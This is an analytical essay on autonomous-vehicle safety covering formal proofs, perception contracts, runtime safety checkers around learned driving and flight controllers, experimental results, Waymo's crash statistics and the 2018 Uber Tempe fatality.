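At ten steps per second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps. If *ε* is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.5% chance of a safe hour. To guarantee no more than one failure in 10 million hours, *ε* would have to be about one in 360 billion. Confirming that rate by observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million hours of driving without a single model error. The proof was supposed to make that much road testing unnecessary. The formula is pessimistic, since most model errors would not cause a crash, but engineers would need other evidence to claim a better figure.

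Some of the model will also have to be learned from data. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions do not show that a learned world model is safe to use. Errors can also enter through what the system observes, what it remembers and how it carries out its plans.

Proponents have two more general replies. The first is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on testing alone, but an explicit assumption can still be false. The second is that an AI system able to threaten humanity would need to plan reliably in the real world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument does not apply to cars, where a network's poor model of the road can itself cause a death.

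Specifications can be wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. For example, a rule might require a car to stay at least two seconds from colliding with any other vehicle, assuming both keep to their current course. A planner rewarded for speed could satisfy the rule by always steering slightly to one side of the car in front and passing within centimetres.

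One proposal is to write the specification for the whole vehicle, since nobody can define correct object detection but "do not hit anyone" is fairly clear. But that rule refers to where people actually are, and the checker has only the sensors' estimates of their positions.

### Pedestrians the checker never receives

A checker cannot protect a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed. The forum post's argument depends on sensors having known failure rates, and manufacturers can measure how often a camera breaks. But a working camera can deliver a clear picture that the network misreads. The rate of these errors isn't fixed, because it depends on what is in front of the car.

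Dietterich made this objection in the comments on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, concluding that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He argued that statistical methods can handle uncertainty about things like those in the training data, but that the network also has to detect when something is new, and nobody can guarantee that it will. He mentioned toddlers, deer, kangaroos and the new kinds of personal transport that companies keep bringing out.

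The post's author accepted this as a general claim but replied that it did not affect the narrower goal of a car that does not cause accidents. That reply works for a pedestrian who jumps out too late for any car to stop, but not for one standing in plain view whom the network fails to detect, because the car would be responsible for that crash under RSS too.

Perception contracts are an attempt to bring these errors into the proof. A contract specifies, for each true state of the car and its surroundings, which readings the perception system might give. Let *x* be the true state, *e* the conditions, such as fog, and *h*(*x*, *e*) the reading. *M*(*x*) is the set of readings that the contract allows, and *R* is a set of safe states that the car must not leave. The contract has to meet two conditions:

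- **Conformance:** *h*(*x*, *e*) is in *M*(*x*) for every state in *R* and all the conditions covered.
- **Correctness:** if the car is in *R* and the controller acts on any reading in *M*(*x*), the next state is also in *R*.

Engineers can prove correctness without looking inside the network, because the proof concerns only the controller, the car's motion and the allowed readings. Conformance concerns the network itself, and engineers usually check it by testing the network on data.

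During a drive the car has the reading but not the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the contract in reverse to find which true states could have produced the reading, and has the controller act on the most dangerous of them. If a contract for fog allows readings between 90% and 125% of the true distance, a reading of 50 metres means the car ahead is between 40 and 56 metres away. A car that needs a 43-metre gap would continue if it acted on the reading, but with the correction it uses 40 metres and brakes.

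Miao and colleagues proved that this keeps the car in *R* if the contract conforms. The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in the most dangerous state is safe in the less dangerous ones. That is reasonable when the only other car is in front, but if another car is following, braking hard for a car that is further ahead than assumed could cause a collision from behind.

Simulator tests of the method covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car had to stay in its lane and behind another vehicle, and it used the RSS formula to brake when a collision threatened. All 54 runs were safe when the simulator supplied the true positions, but only the nine in clear weather were safe when neural networks estimated the positions from images. The other 45, in rain and fog, ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. The braking formula was the same in both cases,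 so the difference came from its inputs.

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe. These runs took an average of only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not avoid danger just by driving very slowly. The theorem was sound, but it assumed that the true state was within the range that the method considered possible, and this was false in the 12 runs that still failed. Miao and colleagues had trained another neural network on 5,000 examples to estimate that range, and it missed the true state 8.8% of the time on separate test data.

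One of the three steering controllers was involved in nine of the 12 failures and another in none, although all three used the same perception and the same estimated range. The controllers probably took the car through different states, including some where the estimated range was less accurate. A contract tested with one controller may therefore be less reliable with another.

The same reasoning applies to the missing pedestrian if engineers treat "nobody detected" as a reading. The true state could then be any state in which the network might miss someone. If the network can miss a person in fog at 30 metres or more but never closer, the car has to be able to stop within 30 metres. With the same reaction time and braking as before, it can drive at up to 66 kilometres per hour. If the network can miss someone 10 metres away, the limit falls to 33 kilometres per hour. If it can miss someone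 at any distance, only a stationary car meets the contract. The proof is easy in each case, but somebody has to show that the network never misses a person at less than the stated distance.

### Faults that the network and checker share

A checker may still be worth having if it rarely misses a dangerous action. If the learned controller proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and an independent checker misses one such proposal in 1,000, a dangerous action gets through once in 10 million hours. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same calculation for separate camera, radar and lidar detectors (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). They multiply the failure rates only if the failures are independent.

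A checker that uses the same perception as the controller does not meet this condition. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the controller plans a path through that person and the checker finds the path clear. Let *p* be the rate of dangerous proposals, *m* the share of ordinary ones that the checker misses and *s* the share that come from sensing errors it has in common with the controller. If the checker misses all of the shared errors, the rate at which dangerous actions get through is

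*p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*].

With *p* at one in 10,000 hours and *m* at one in 1,000, a small value of *s* makes a large difference:

| Share of dangerous proposals from shared sensing errors | A dangerous action gets through about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million hours |
| 0.1% | 5 million hours |
| 1% | 910,000 hours |
| 10% | 99,000 hours |

These figures are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. When the shared portion is 10%, making the checker ten times better at catching other errors reduces the overall rate by less than 1%, while halving the shared portion almost halves it. A developer in that position should therefore spend money on separate sensing before spending more on proving the checker correct.

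Separate sensors help only if they fail for different reasons. Heavy rain can affect both cameras and lidar, and two networks trained on the same recordings may both fail to recognise a person in an unusual costume. Engineers have to measure how often the errors coincide, which takes a lot of data because each error is rare on its own.

### Absent or impossible

In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on learned driving systems published up to June 2026. They found that most public work reports better benchmark results or adds features such as emergency braking, but offers few formal guarantees. Many of the benchmark results are also weak evidence, because a common test compares the planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording, which cannot show whether the car would recover from its own mistakes.

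Companies may have unpublished guarantees that are stronger than those in the survey. Guan and colleagues left out proprietary systems that lacked enough technical detail, and they acknowledge that public research may underrepresent the industry's safety work. But outsiders could not examine the assumptions behind an unpublished proof, so it would give them no assurance.

Dickson goes further, arguing that proofs that machines cannot cause harm would be so valuable that several would already exist if they were remotely practical. The lack of examples is good evidence that such proofs are difficult, but methods can improve quickly, as they did for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that current methods cannot give strong assurance for the most advanced AI systems, but that further research might.

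Faster computers will not solve the problem that Dietterich identified, however, because nobody can mathematically define every image that contains a pedestrian. Without assumptions about what a car will meet or how well it sees, researchers therefore cannot guarantee that it will never hit anyone on an open road, however much effort they make.

Guarantees that depend on stated assumptions exist even for a few systems with learned perception. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work that used perception contracts to verify a camera-based lane-keeping system and a drone's automated landing. End-to-end driving mostly lacks such guarantees, partly because methods such as control barrier functions and reachability analysis are hard to scale to a network that drives from camera images among many other vehicles.

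Guan and colleagues expect that practical systems will need a checker around the learned planner. They ask researchers to report how often the checker intervenes, how this affects progress and comfort, and what share of dangerous plans it catches. That share depends heavily on how researchers measure it. With the numbers above, if 10% of dangerous plans come from sensing errors that the planner and checker share, the checker would catch 99.9% of dangerous plans in a test that gave it true positions from a simulator, but only about 90% in a test with the car's own sensors.

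## Experiments in simulation, on test tracks and in flight

The most direct way to find out what a checker contributes is to run the same learned planner through the same traffic with and without the checker. Researchers then need to record collisions, distance covered and the number of interventions. They need the distance because a car that never moves would score well on collisions alone. The number of interventions shows how much of the driving the planner still does, since a checker could end up replacing every command.

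In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues made this comparison with two kinds of trained network. The ordinary agent was penalised in training for collisions and rewarded for speed and keeping right. The hostile agent was trained to crash, with rewards for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes. The checker compared the gap ahead with the RSS minimum distance. Each combination of agent, road and rule had 50 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds.

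There were 210 crashes in 400 runs without a checker and one crash in 800 runs with a checker. Those totals overstate the benefit, because the hostile agents caused 200 of the 210 crashes. The ordinary agent on a three-lane road is a better guide. It crashed in 10 of 100 runs without the checker and in none of 100 with it, covering about two kilometres per run in both cases.

The single-lane results, with one decision per second, show why one measure is not enough.

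| Agent and rule | Crashes in 50 runs | Average distance | Commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checker | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| Ordinary, strictest rule | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| Ordinary, RSS distance | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| Ordinary, RSS distance and speeding up | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| Hostile, no checker | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| Hostile, strictest rule | 0 | 1.34 km | 63% |
| Hostile, RSS distance | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |

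The strictest rule brakes the car unless it has enough room to stop from its top speed behind a stationary vehicle. The ordinary agent never crashed on this road, so the rule had no crashes to prevent, but it cut the distance driven from 970 metres to 80. Although the rule changed only 15% of commands, its early braking let the traffic ahead drive out of view. With no gap to measure, the checker stopped intervening, and the network, which slows down on an empty road, brought the car to a halt.

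The ordinary agent drove furthest under a rule that also sped the car up when the gap was well above the minimum. This rule replaced 40% of the agent's commands, so the extra distance is weak evidence of the network's own driving ability. On the three-lane road, the rules changed nearly half of the ordinary agent's commands, partly because they also moved the car to the right whenever that lane was free. The published percentages do not separate changes that avoided a crash from changes of driving style.

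Bombarda and colleagues had also proved with a model checker that their rules give the right command, for example that the car slows down whenever the gap is too small. There was still one crash with the checker, because the simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead. Cars in other lanes could fill all four places, so the checker received no data about the car ahead in its own lane until too late. The same agent did not crash in 100 runs when it made two decisions per second instead of one.

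### What caution costs

A cautious checker can also create dangers that collision counts do not measure. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared three filters in 120 ten-second scenarios from recorded traffic. The planner imitated human drivers but was made reckless by adding 1 metre per second squared of acceleration. One filter assumed the worst of every other driver, another evenly split the duty to avoid a crash, and the third learned from recordings how drivers share that duty.

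The worst-case filter had the fewest safety violations, but its car covered the least distance and spent significant time off the drivable surface. The learned filter had slightly more violations but balanced safety and progress better. However, it had learned how drivers usually accommodate each other, while a safety filter is meant to guard against drivers who accommodate others less than usual.

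Deciding when to switch to a fallback controller involves a similar choice. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scored several switching rules by how long the untrusted controller stayed in charge and how close the vehicle came to a collision. Scenarios in which two of the established rules violated safety were common. One of these rules, based on reachability analysis, was supposed to be the state of the art in safety. The paper's proposed alternative learned when to switch and did better on these measures, but it uses a neural network to decide, which brings back the problem that a simple checker was meant to avoid.

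*RTA-IR* (2023) uses an explicit rule to switch control between a network trained to imitate expert driving demonstrations and two verifiable safety controllers. A decision module based on RSS hands control to one of the safety controllers when the network's command is unsafe. It returns control to the network once it has confirmed that this is safe, so a brief intervention need not lead to a long period of slow driving. RTA-IR was safer and more efficient than a baseline method at two traffic densities, but both tests used the same driving task.

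### Safe driving that fails the mission

A car can stay within every safety limit and still fail to complete its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car a mission with checkpoints to pass, restricted zones to avoid and a limited fuel budget. They then inserted faulty commands, such as ones that would make the car skip a checkpoint or use so much fuel that it could no longer reach its goal.

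The monitor predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, or if the mission would become impossible. The fallback controller then slows the car and follows the lane. In the main experiment, an ordinary rule-based program gave the commands, and each method was tested on the same 108 combinations of traffic, layout and fault.

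Without any checker, the car completed 44% of its missions. It also completed 44% with a Simplex system that checked only driving safety, which could not improve the rate because it had no information about checkpoints, zones or fuel. With the new monitor, the car completed 73%, and restricted-zone violations fell from 0.31 to 0.15 per run.

A more telling comparison was with a monitor that applied the mission rules only to the present moment. It detected some of the faults and triggered an average of 30 fallbacks per run, but completed only 44% of missions because it often acted too late to save them. The new monitor triggered about five fallbacks per run. When Tsai and Hariri limited it to predicting one step ahead, it completed 52% of missions and triggered 17 fallbacks per run. With four steps, it completed 72%.

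In a smaller test, a network already trained for motorway driving issued the commands. Over 36 runs per method, the network completed 28% of missions on its own, 25% with the Simplex system and 75% with the new monitor. The margins of error are about 15 percentage points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The experiment shows much less about collisions. In the main test, 24 of the new monitor's 30 failed missions involved a failure of driving safety, which is more than a fifth of all 108 runs. The fallback controller intervened in all 30 but did not save the mission. Tsai and Hariri reasonably conclude that the fallback needs to be stronger. However, they do not give the number of driving-safety failures for the other methods, so these results do not show whether the monitor made crashes more or less frequent.

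In runs without faults, the monitor still rejected 1% to 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. Mission success in these runs varied between 67% and 100% with no clear pattern. The published averages are consistent with only six runs per setting, which would be too few to base a choice of setting on.

### Rules that measure without intervening

Written rules can also provide evidence about a controller without overriding it. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system that companies and researchers use on real vehicles. The controller steers and accelerates the car along a planned path. It is conventional rather than learned, but its code is still too complicated to prove correct directly.

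Ishii instead proved two properties of a simplified model in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Strauss and Mitsch used for RSS. The first is that if every command meets certain constraints, the vehicle stays within a narrow band around the route to its next target point and has the right speed if it gets there. The second is that while the vehicle is moving and the point is still ahead, some sequence of commands will take the vehicle there. Ishii then recorded Autoware's behaviour in simulation and checked afterwards whether its commands had met the constraints. The proof that the vehicle stays in the band applied to the stretches of driving where the commands had met them.

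The tests covered 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in two simulators. With a tolerance of 20 centimetres and 0.8 metres per second, Autoware met the constraints and reached the target in 84% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77% in the more detailed one. No stretch met the constraints but missed the target, at any tolerance tested. This result adds to the proof, which shows that the target is reachable but not that Autoware's own commands will reach it.

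With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the success rate was 64% in the simpler simulator and 44% in the more detailed one. The simpler simulator moves the car according to the same basic equations from which Ishii derived the model, so some of the agreement between the model and that simulator was built in. The proof is also about following a path, so it does not show that the car would avoid a pedestrian on that path.

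*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal logic to score learned controllers whose internal workings an inspector cannot see. Each rule gives a run a pass or fail and a margin. Under a speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour, for example, a run that peaks at 102 scores −12. The inspector passes the scores to the developer, who changes the rewards and retrains the network. The method does not check the network's commands while it runs.

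The experiments used a driver in the video game *Mario Kart* and a small wheeled robot in simulation. The table gives the share of 100 runs that followed each rule.

| Rule | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Game: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Game: wait for a sharp turn to end before accelerating | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: end a sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
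| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The gains in the table average 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues report an average of 43.8, which is the result if the gain on the robot's sharp turns is 53 points, as a caption states, instead of the table's 27.

A higher pass rate did not always mean milder failures, and a developer who looked only at pass rates would miss this. The game driver left the track far less often, but its worst excursion was as bad as before. It also broke the rule about accelerating in turns less often, but its violations were more severe on average.

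It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the rules. Sakano and colleagues describe the robot's first network as under-trained, and the second had a few hundred more rounds of practice as well as new rewards. They did not train a third network with the old rewards for as long as the second, which would have separated the effect of the new rewards from that of the extra practice. They report that on a real robot, the retrained network took a smoother path but turned more often than in simulation. The abstract gives a 27% improvement for the real robot, but the 27-point gain was measured in simulation.

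### A test car and foam obstacles

Real vehicles have carried checkers of this kind for over a decade. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated one in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Althoff's group in Munich later developed the idea into a safety layer that works with any planner. The layer predicts every movement that other road users could legally make, and it always has a fail-safe manoeuvre ready that ends in a state where the car can remain safe. If the layer cannot verify the planner's next move, the car carries out that manoeuvre.

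Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested the verification layer on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that ignored other road users. They call the guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car causes no accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules.

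*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) also reports over a hundred tests in a BMW 7 Series. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car swerve from side to side as it approached a foam vehicle, and the safety layer stopped the car before it reached the vehicle. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the hard shoulder. These tests showed that the BMW could carry out the fail-safe manoeuvres with its real brakes and steering, but not how well it would detect and track a real car cutting in.

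The pedestrian tests assumed that nobody on foot moves faster than 2 metres per second, a brisk walk, so the guarantee again did not cover a running child.

The Munich group also examined how often the layer would intervene in normal traffic. They recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and applied the layer to the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, it failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.6%. The researchers judged 47 of these interventions justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. The other 54 were false alarms, mostly because the software did not yet include right-of-way rules.

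The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. That seems tolerable for passengers, but perhaps not for drivers behind. Pek's user study of an adaptive cruise control system suggested that the safety layer made people feel safer and more comfortable. These results don't measure how many crashes the layer would prevent, because the comparison was with a human driver who was mostly driving well.

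### Learned controllers in aircraft

Aircraft developers can put a checker around a learned controller before they trust it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this approach, called runtime assurance, lets engineers test new control methods on actual hardware without giving up safety.

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system that learned when to hand an aircraft over to a recovery controller. In a detailed flight simulator, it consistently did better than a rule that engineers had designed by hand. The recovery was final, like opening a parachute, so the tests did not cover the harder question of when to return control.

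In 2022 Nathaniel Hamilton, Kerianne Hobbs of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues compared agents trained with and without runtime assurance. They found that agents trained with it risk becoming dependent on it, since they may never learn to avoid the situations in which the checker intervenes. Testing such an agent with and without the checker can therefore overstate the checker's benefit, because the agent performs worse alone than one that learned without it. Bombarda and colleagues avoided this problem because they added the checker after their agents had finished training.

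The best-known flight tests used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put learned agents in control of it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. By the end, the agents were flying practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the two aircraft had come within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

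Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, and DARPA said the pilots did not need to do so during the dogfights. The X-62A was built to test experimental flight software, and its monitors return control to the safety pilot when that software exceeds preset limits. The agents were also expected to respect the safety norms that human pilots follow in practice combat.

DARPA's announcement did not state the numerical limits or how often the agents came close to them. There were also no comparison flights without the safeguards, because they would have been too dangerous. The tests are good evidence that learned agents can fly close to another aircraft under supervision, but they do not show how much of the safety came from the agents, the monitors or the pilots. More than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed over the 21 flights, so the results come from more than one version.

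Another DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), began in 2022. It funds systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, on the premise that the two have opposite weaknesses. Neural networks can handle noisy data, but people cannot follow how they reach their outputs. People can inspect symbolic methods and prove things about them, but these methods are not robust when the data are noisy or the world does not match their description. DARPA plans to demonstrate the combined systems in a reconnaissance mission in a crowded city.

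Teams in the programme have published individual methods, but DARPA does not appear to have released results for the programme as a whole. In particular, there is no public comparison of a hybrid system with a purely learned one on the same mission.

### Rare crashes and chosen scenarios

Even without a single crash, these experiments can't rule out a high crash rate. Bombarda and colleagues' ordinary agent completed 100 three-lane runs with the checker without crashing. With 95% confidence, this rules out a crash rate above about 3% per run. But a run lasts only 100 seconds, so the true rate could still be about one crash per hour. All 800 runs with a checker total at most 22 hours, far too little to estimate the rate of fatal accidents.

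Running the simulator for longer would narrow this range, but only for events that the simulator can produce. It cannot produce a kangaroo on the motorway, for example, unless someone has programmed one. Sakano and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address rare events or how well the test runs cover the possible situations.

Simulators also tend to make checking unrealistically easy. The motorway simulator gave Bombarda and colleagues' checker the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly. Tests by Miao and colleagues showed how much worse a braking rule can perform when networks have to estimate those positions from images. A result obtained with true positions is best read as an upper limit on how well the checker could perform in a car.

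Faults in the software that runs an experiment can also distort its results. An earlier version of the Autoware study counted 41 routes in the detailed simulator as failures, and Ishii later attributed most of the problem to a probable fault in how the batch of tests had run. After the correction, 19 of the 163 routes in that simulator still produced no usable record because planning or control had failed, as did seven in the simpler one. The published success rates exclude these routes. Because runs tended to fail on the sharpest curves, the rates probably overstate the controller's performance.

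Most of these researchers also chose the scenarios for testing their own methods. Tsai and Hariri placed their faults near checkpoints, zone boundaries and fuel bottlenecks, which their monitor checks. That is a sensible way to find out whether a monitor works at all, but it does not show how common such faults are. Bombarda and colleagues took their simulator and agents from a shared research challenge, which gave them less room to favour their own method. They still chose the length of each run, and extended it from 40 to 100 seconds after seeing that the ordinary agent drove worse over time.

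In a stronger test, someone else would choose the scenarios after the developers had finalized the checker and its settings. For a military system, whoever chooses the scenarios should also try to defeat it, as an enemy would.

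## The record of automated vehicles on public roads

On public roads nobody chooses the scenarios, so a fleet that drives far enough will meet situations that no researcher thought to program. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers.

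American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. If an automated fleet had the same rate *F*, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be

(1 − *F*)ⁿ.

For 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse, this chance has to fall to 5%, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F* ≈ 275 million miles.

Human drivers would have three deaths on average over 275 million miles. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time of Kalra and Paddock's study, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

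Waymo has since come close to that distance by carrying passengers, and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and at least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stationary vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after running into the back of a Waymo. Neither crash appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the death rate for human drivers also includes deaths the driver did not cause.

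With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. On the miles driven so far, the true rate could still be 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the national average. That comparison is rough because the average includes motorways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to judge its fatality rate. If automated vehicles had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

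The method is older than automated cars. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, complains that the RAND report ignores two aerospace papers published almost 25 years earlier. A researcher in the same discussion prefers to ask how much mileage adds to developers' existing evidence. Suppose proofs and tests made engineers 80% sure that a car's death rate was a tenth of the human rate, with a 20% chance that it equalled the human rate. A hundred million miles without a death would raise their confidence in the lower rate to 91%. This result depends heavily on the initial 80%, so somebody still has to justify the evidence from before the release.

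### Which injuries the data can settle

Less severe crashes happen often enough to compare with those of human drivers. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. The counts below come from its published rates and reductions.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo, actual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
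| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Although three crashes is a small number, it is too far below the expected 58 to be due to chance. If the benchmark is right, the reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%.

These are a company's figures about its own product, but outsiders can check the crash reports behind them. Waymo's researchers have also published their methods and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. A later paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

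The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Companies have to report even minor damage, but people often don't, so the researchers first removed crashes that a person would probably not have reported to the police. After this adjustment, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

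The injury result is the best supported, because IIHS and Waymo reached almost the same figure by different methods. The 68% figure relies more on judgement, since the researchers had to decide which minor crashes people would have reported.

The results also depend on which human drivers the cars are compared with. The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the cars would compare less well with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for that group because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Ignoring the time of day, however, makes the cars look less safe than they are. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that the cars drove disproportionately at night, when human crash rates are higher. After adjusting for this, they found 90% fewer serious or fatal crashes than with human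 drivers over 127 million miles, with a margin of error from 78% to 100%.

Automated vehicles can also be compared with taxis. A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Miller (2026) disputes the report in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*. Waymo says that no public data exist for a proper comparison with taxis. Serious crashes are so few that the result can change depending on how a study defines a serious injury or involvement in a crash.

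The data therefore show that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. The difference is also large for serious injuries, though measured less precisely, but the data do not establish whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes. These findings apply only to Waymo. IIHS found that no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* includes those companies by comparing the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage but cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

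Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The reduction was much smaller for crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. A written rule on following distance can stop a car from hitting the one in front but not from being hit from behind, and Waymo's summary does not separate these two kinds of crash.

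### What the companies have built

Waymo's cars have something like a checker. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model that combines camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. A separate onboard layer then verifies the path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), this layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

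The same post calls the layer "AI-based" and says the layer uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer is therefore not purely written logic. Some of the limits may be simple formulas whose properties an engineer could prove, but Waymo has not said which parts are written and which are learned.

Waymo also calls the layer independent, but this is hard to assess because, according to its earlier description, the model that generates the path also produces signals for validating it. If the layer relies on those signals to locate people, it may miss the same pedestrians that the planner misses. Waymo could clarify this by publishing what the layer receives from its own sensors and software.

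Waymo defends the design by arguing that an end-to-end system is not safe enough on its own. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried such systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). The company gave no results from the trials. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start.

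NVIDIA's arrangement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA is closer to Sha's Simplex architecture. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in January 2026 that an evaluator determines whether the car relies on the end-to-end network in the current situation or falls back on the classical safety stack. This is the company's description, and it does not appear to have published how often the evaluator switches or what happens when it does. The CLA also needs a driver watching the road, so its crash rate would reflect the driver's performance as well as that of both systems.

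Tesla, by contrast, said in its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving that a single network for city streets was "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that also needs constant supervision. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, wrote that codifying human values is "incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. One of his examples was a large puddle that a car could avoid by briefly entering the oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane would usually be right, but a person who could see that the road was empty would probably go round the puddle. He also argued that programmers cannot cleanly define what a perception system should pass to a planner, whereas one network can learn what matters.

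Jeffrey Hawke and colleagues at Wayve, a British company, had made a similar case in 2021. They called for "a recipe for driving with machine learning" and argued that the industry was still building on decisions from a decade earlier. Wayve says that a driving system trained with machine learning can drive in unfamiliar cities without a detailed map of each one, and it has demonstrated its cars in many cities with a person ready to take over.

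The puddle example is a good argument against relying only on fixed rules, but not against having a checker. A ranked rulebook could allow a car to cross the line when the other lane is clear and still forbid it when another car is coming. Tesla and Wayve have not published a driverless crash rate with the mileage it is based on, so their claim that learning handles unusual situations better has not been tested with the kind of data Waymo provides.

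### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road outside a crosswalk. The test driver had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, used the car's logs to reconstruct what the software had done.

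Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was more than 100 metres away, roughly four times the distance it needed to stop. Over the next four seconds, as she walked steadily across the road, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, a rule discarded the record of her earlier movement. Another rule treated unknown objects as stationary.

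The designers had not planned for pedestrians outside crossings. The software recognised only 1.2 seconds before the impact that the woman would be in the car's path.

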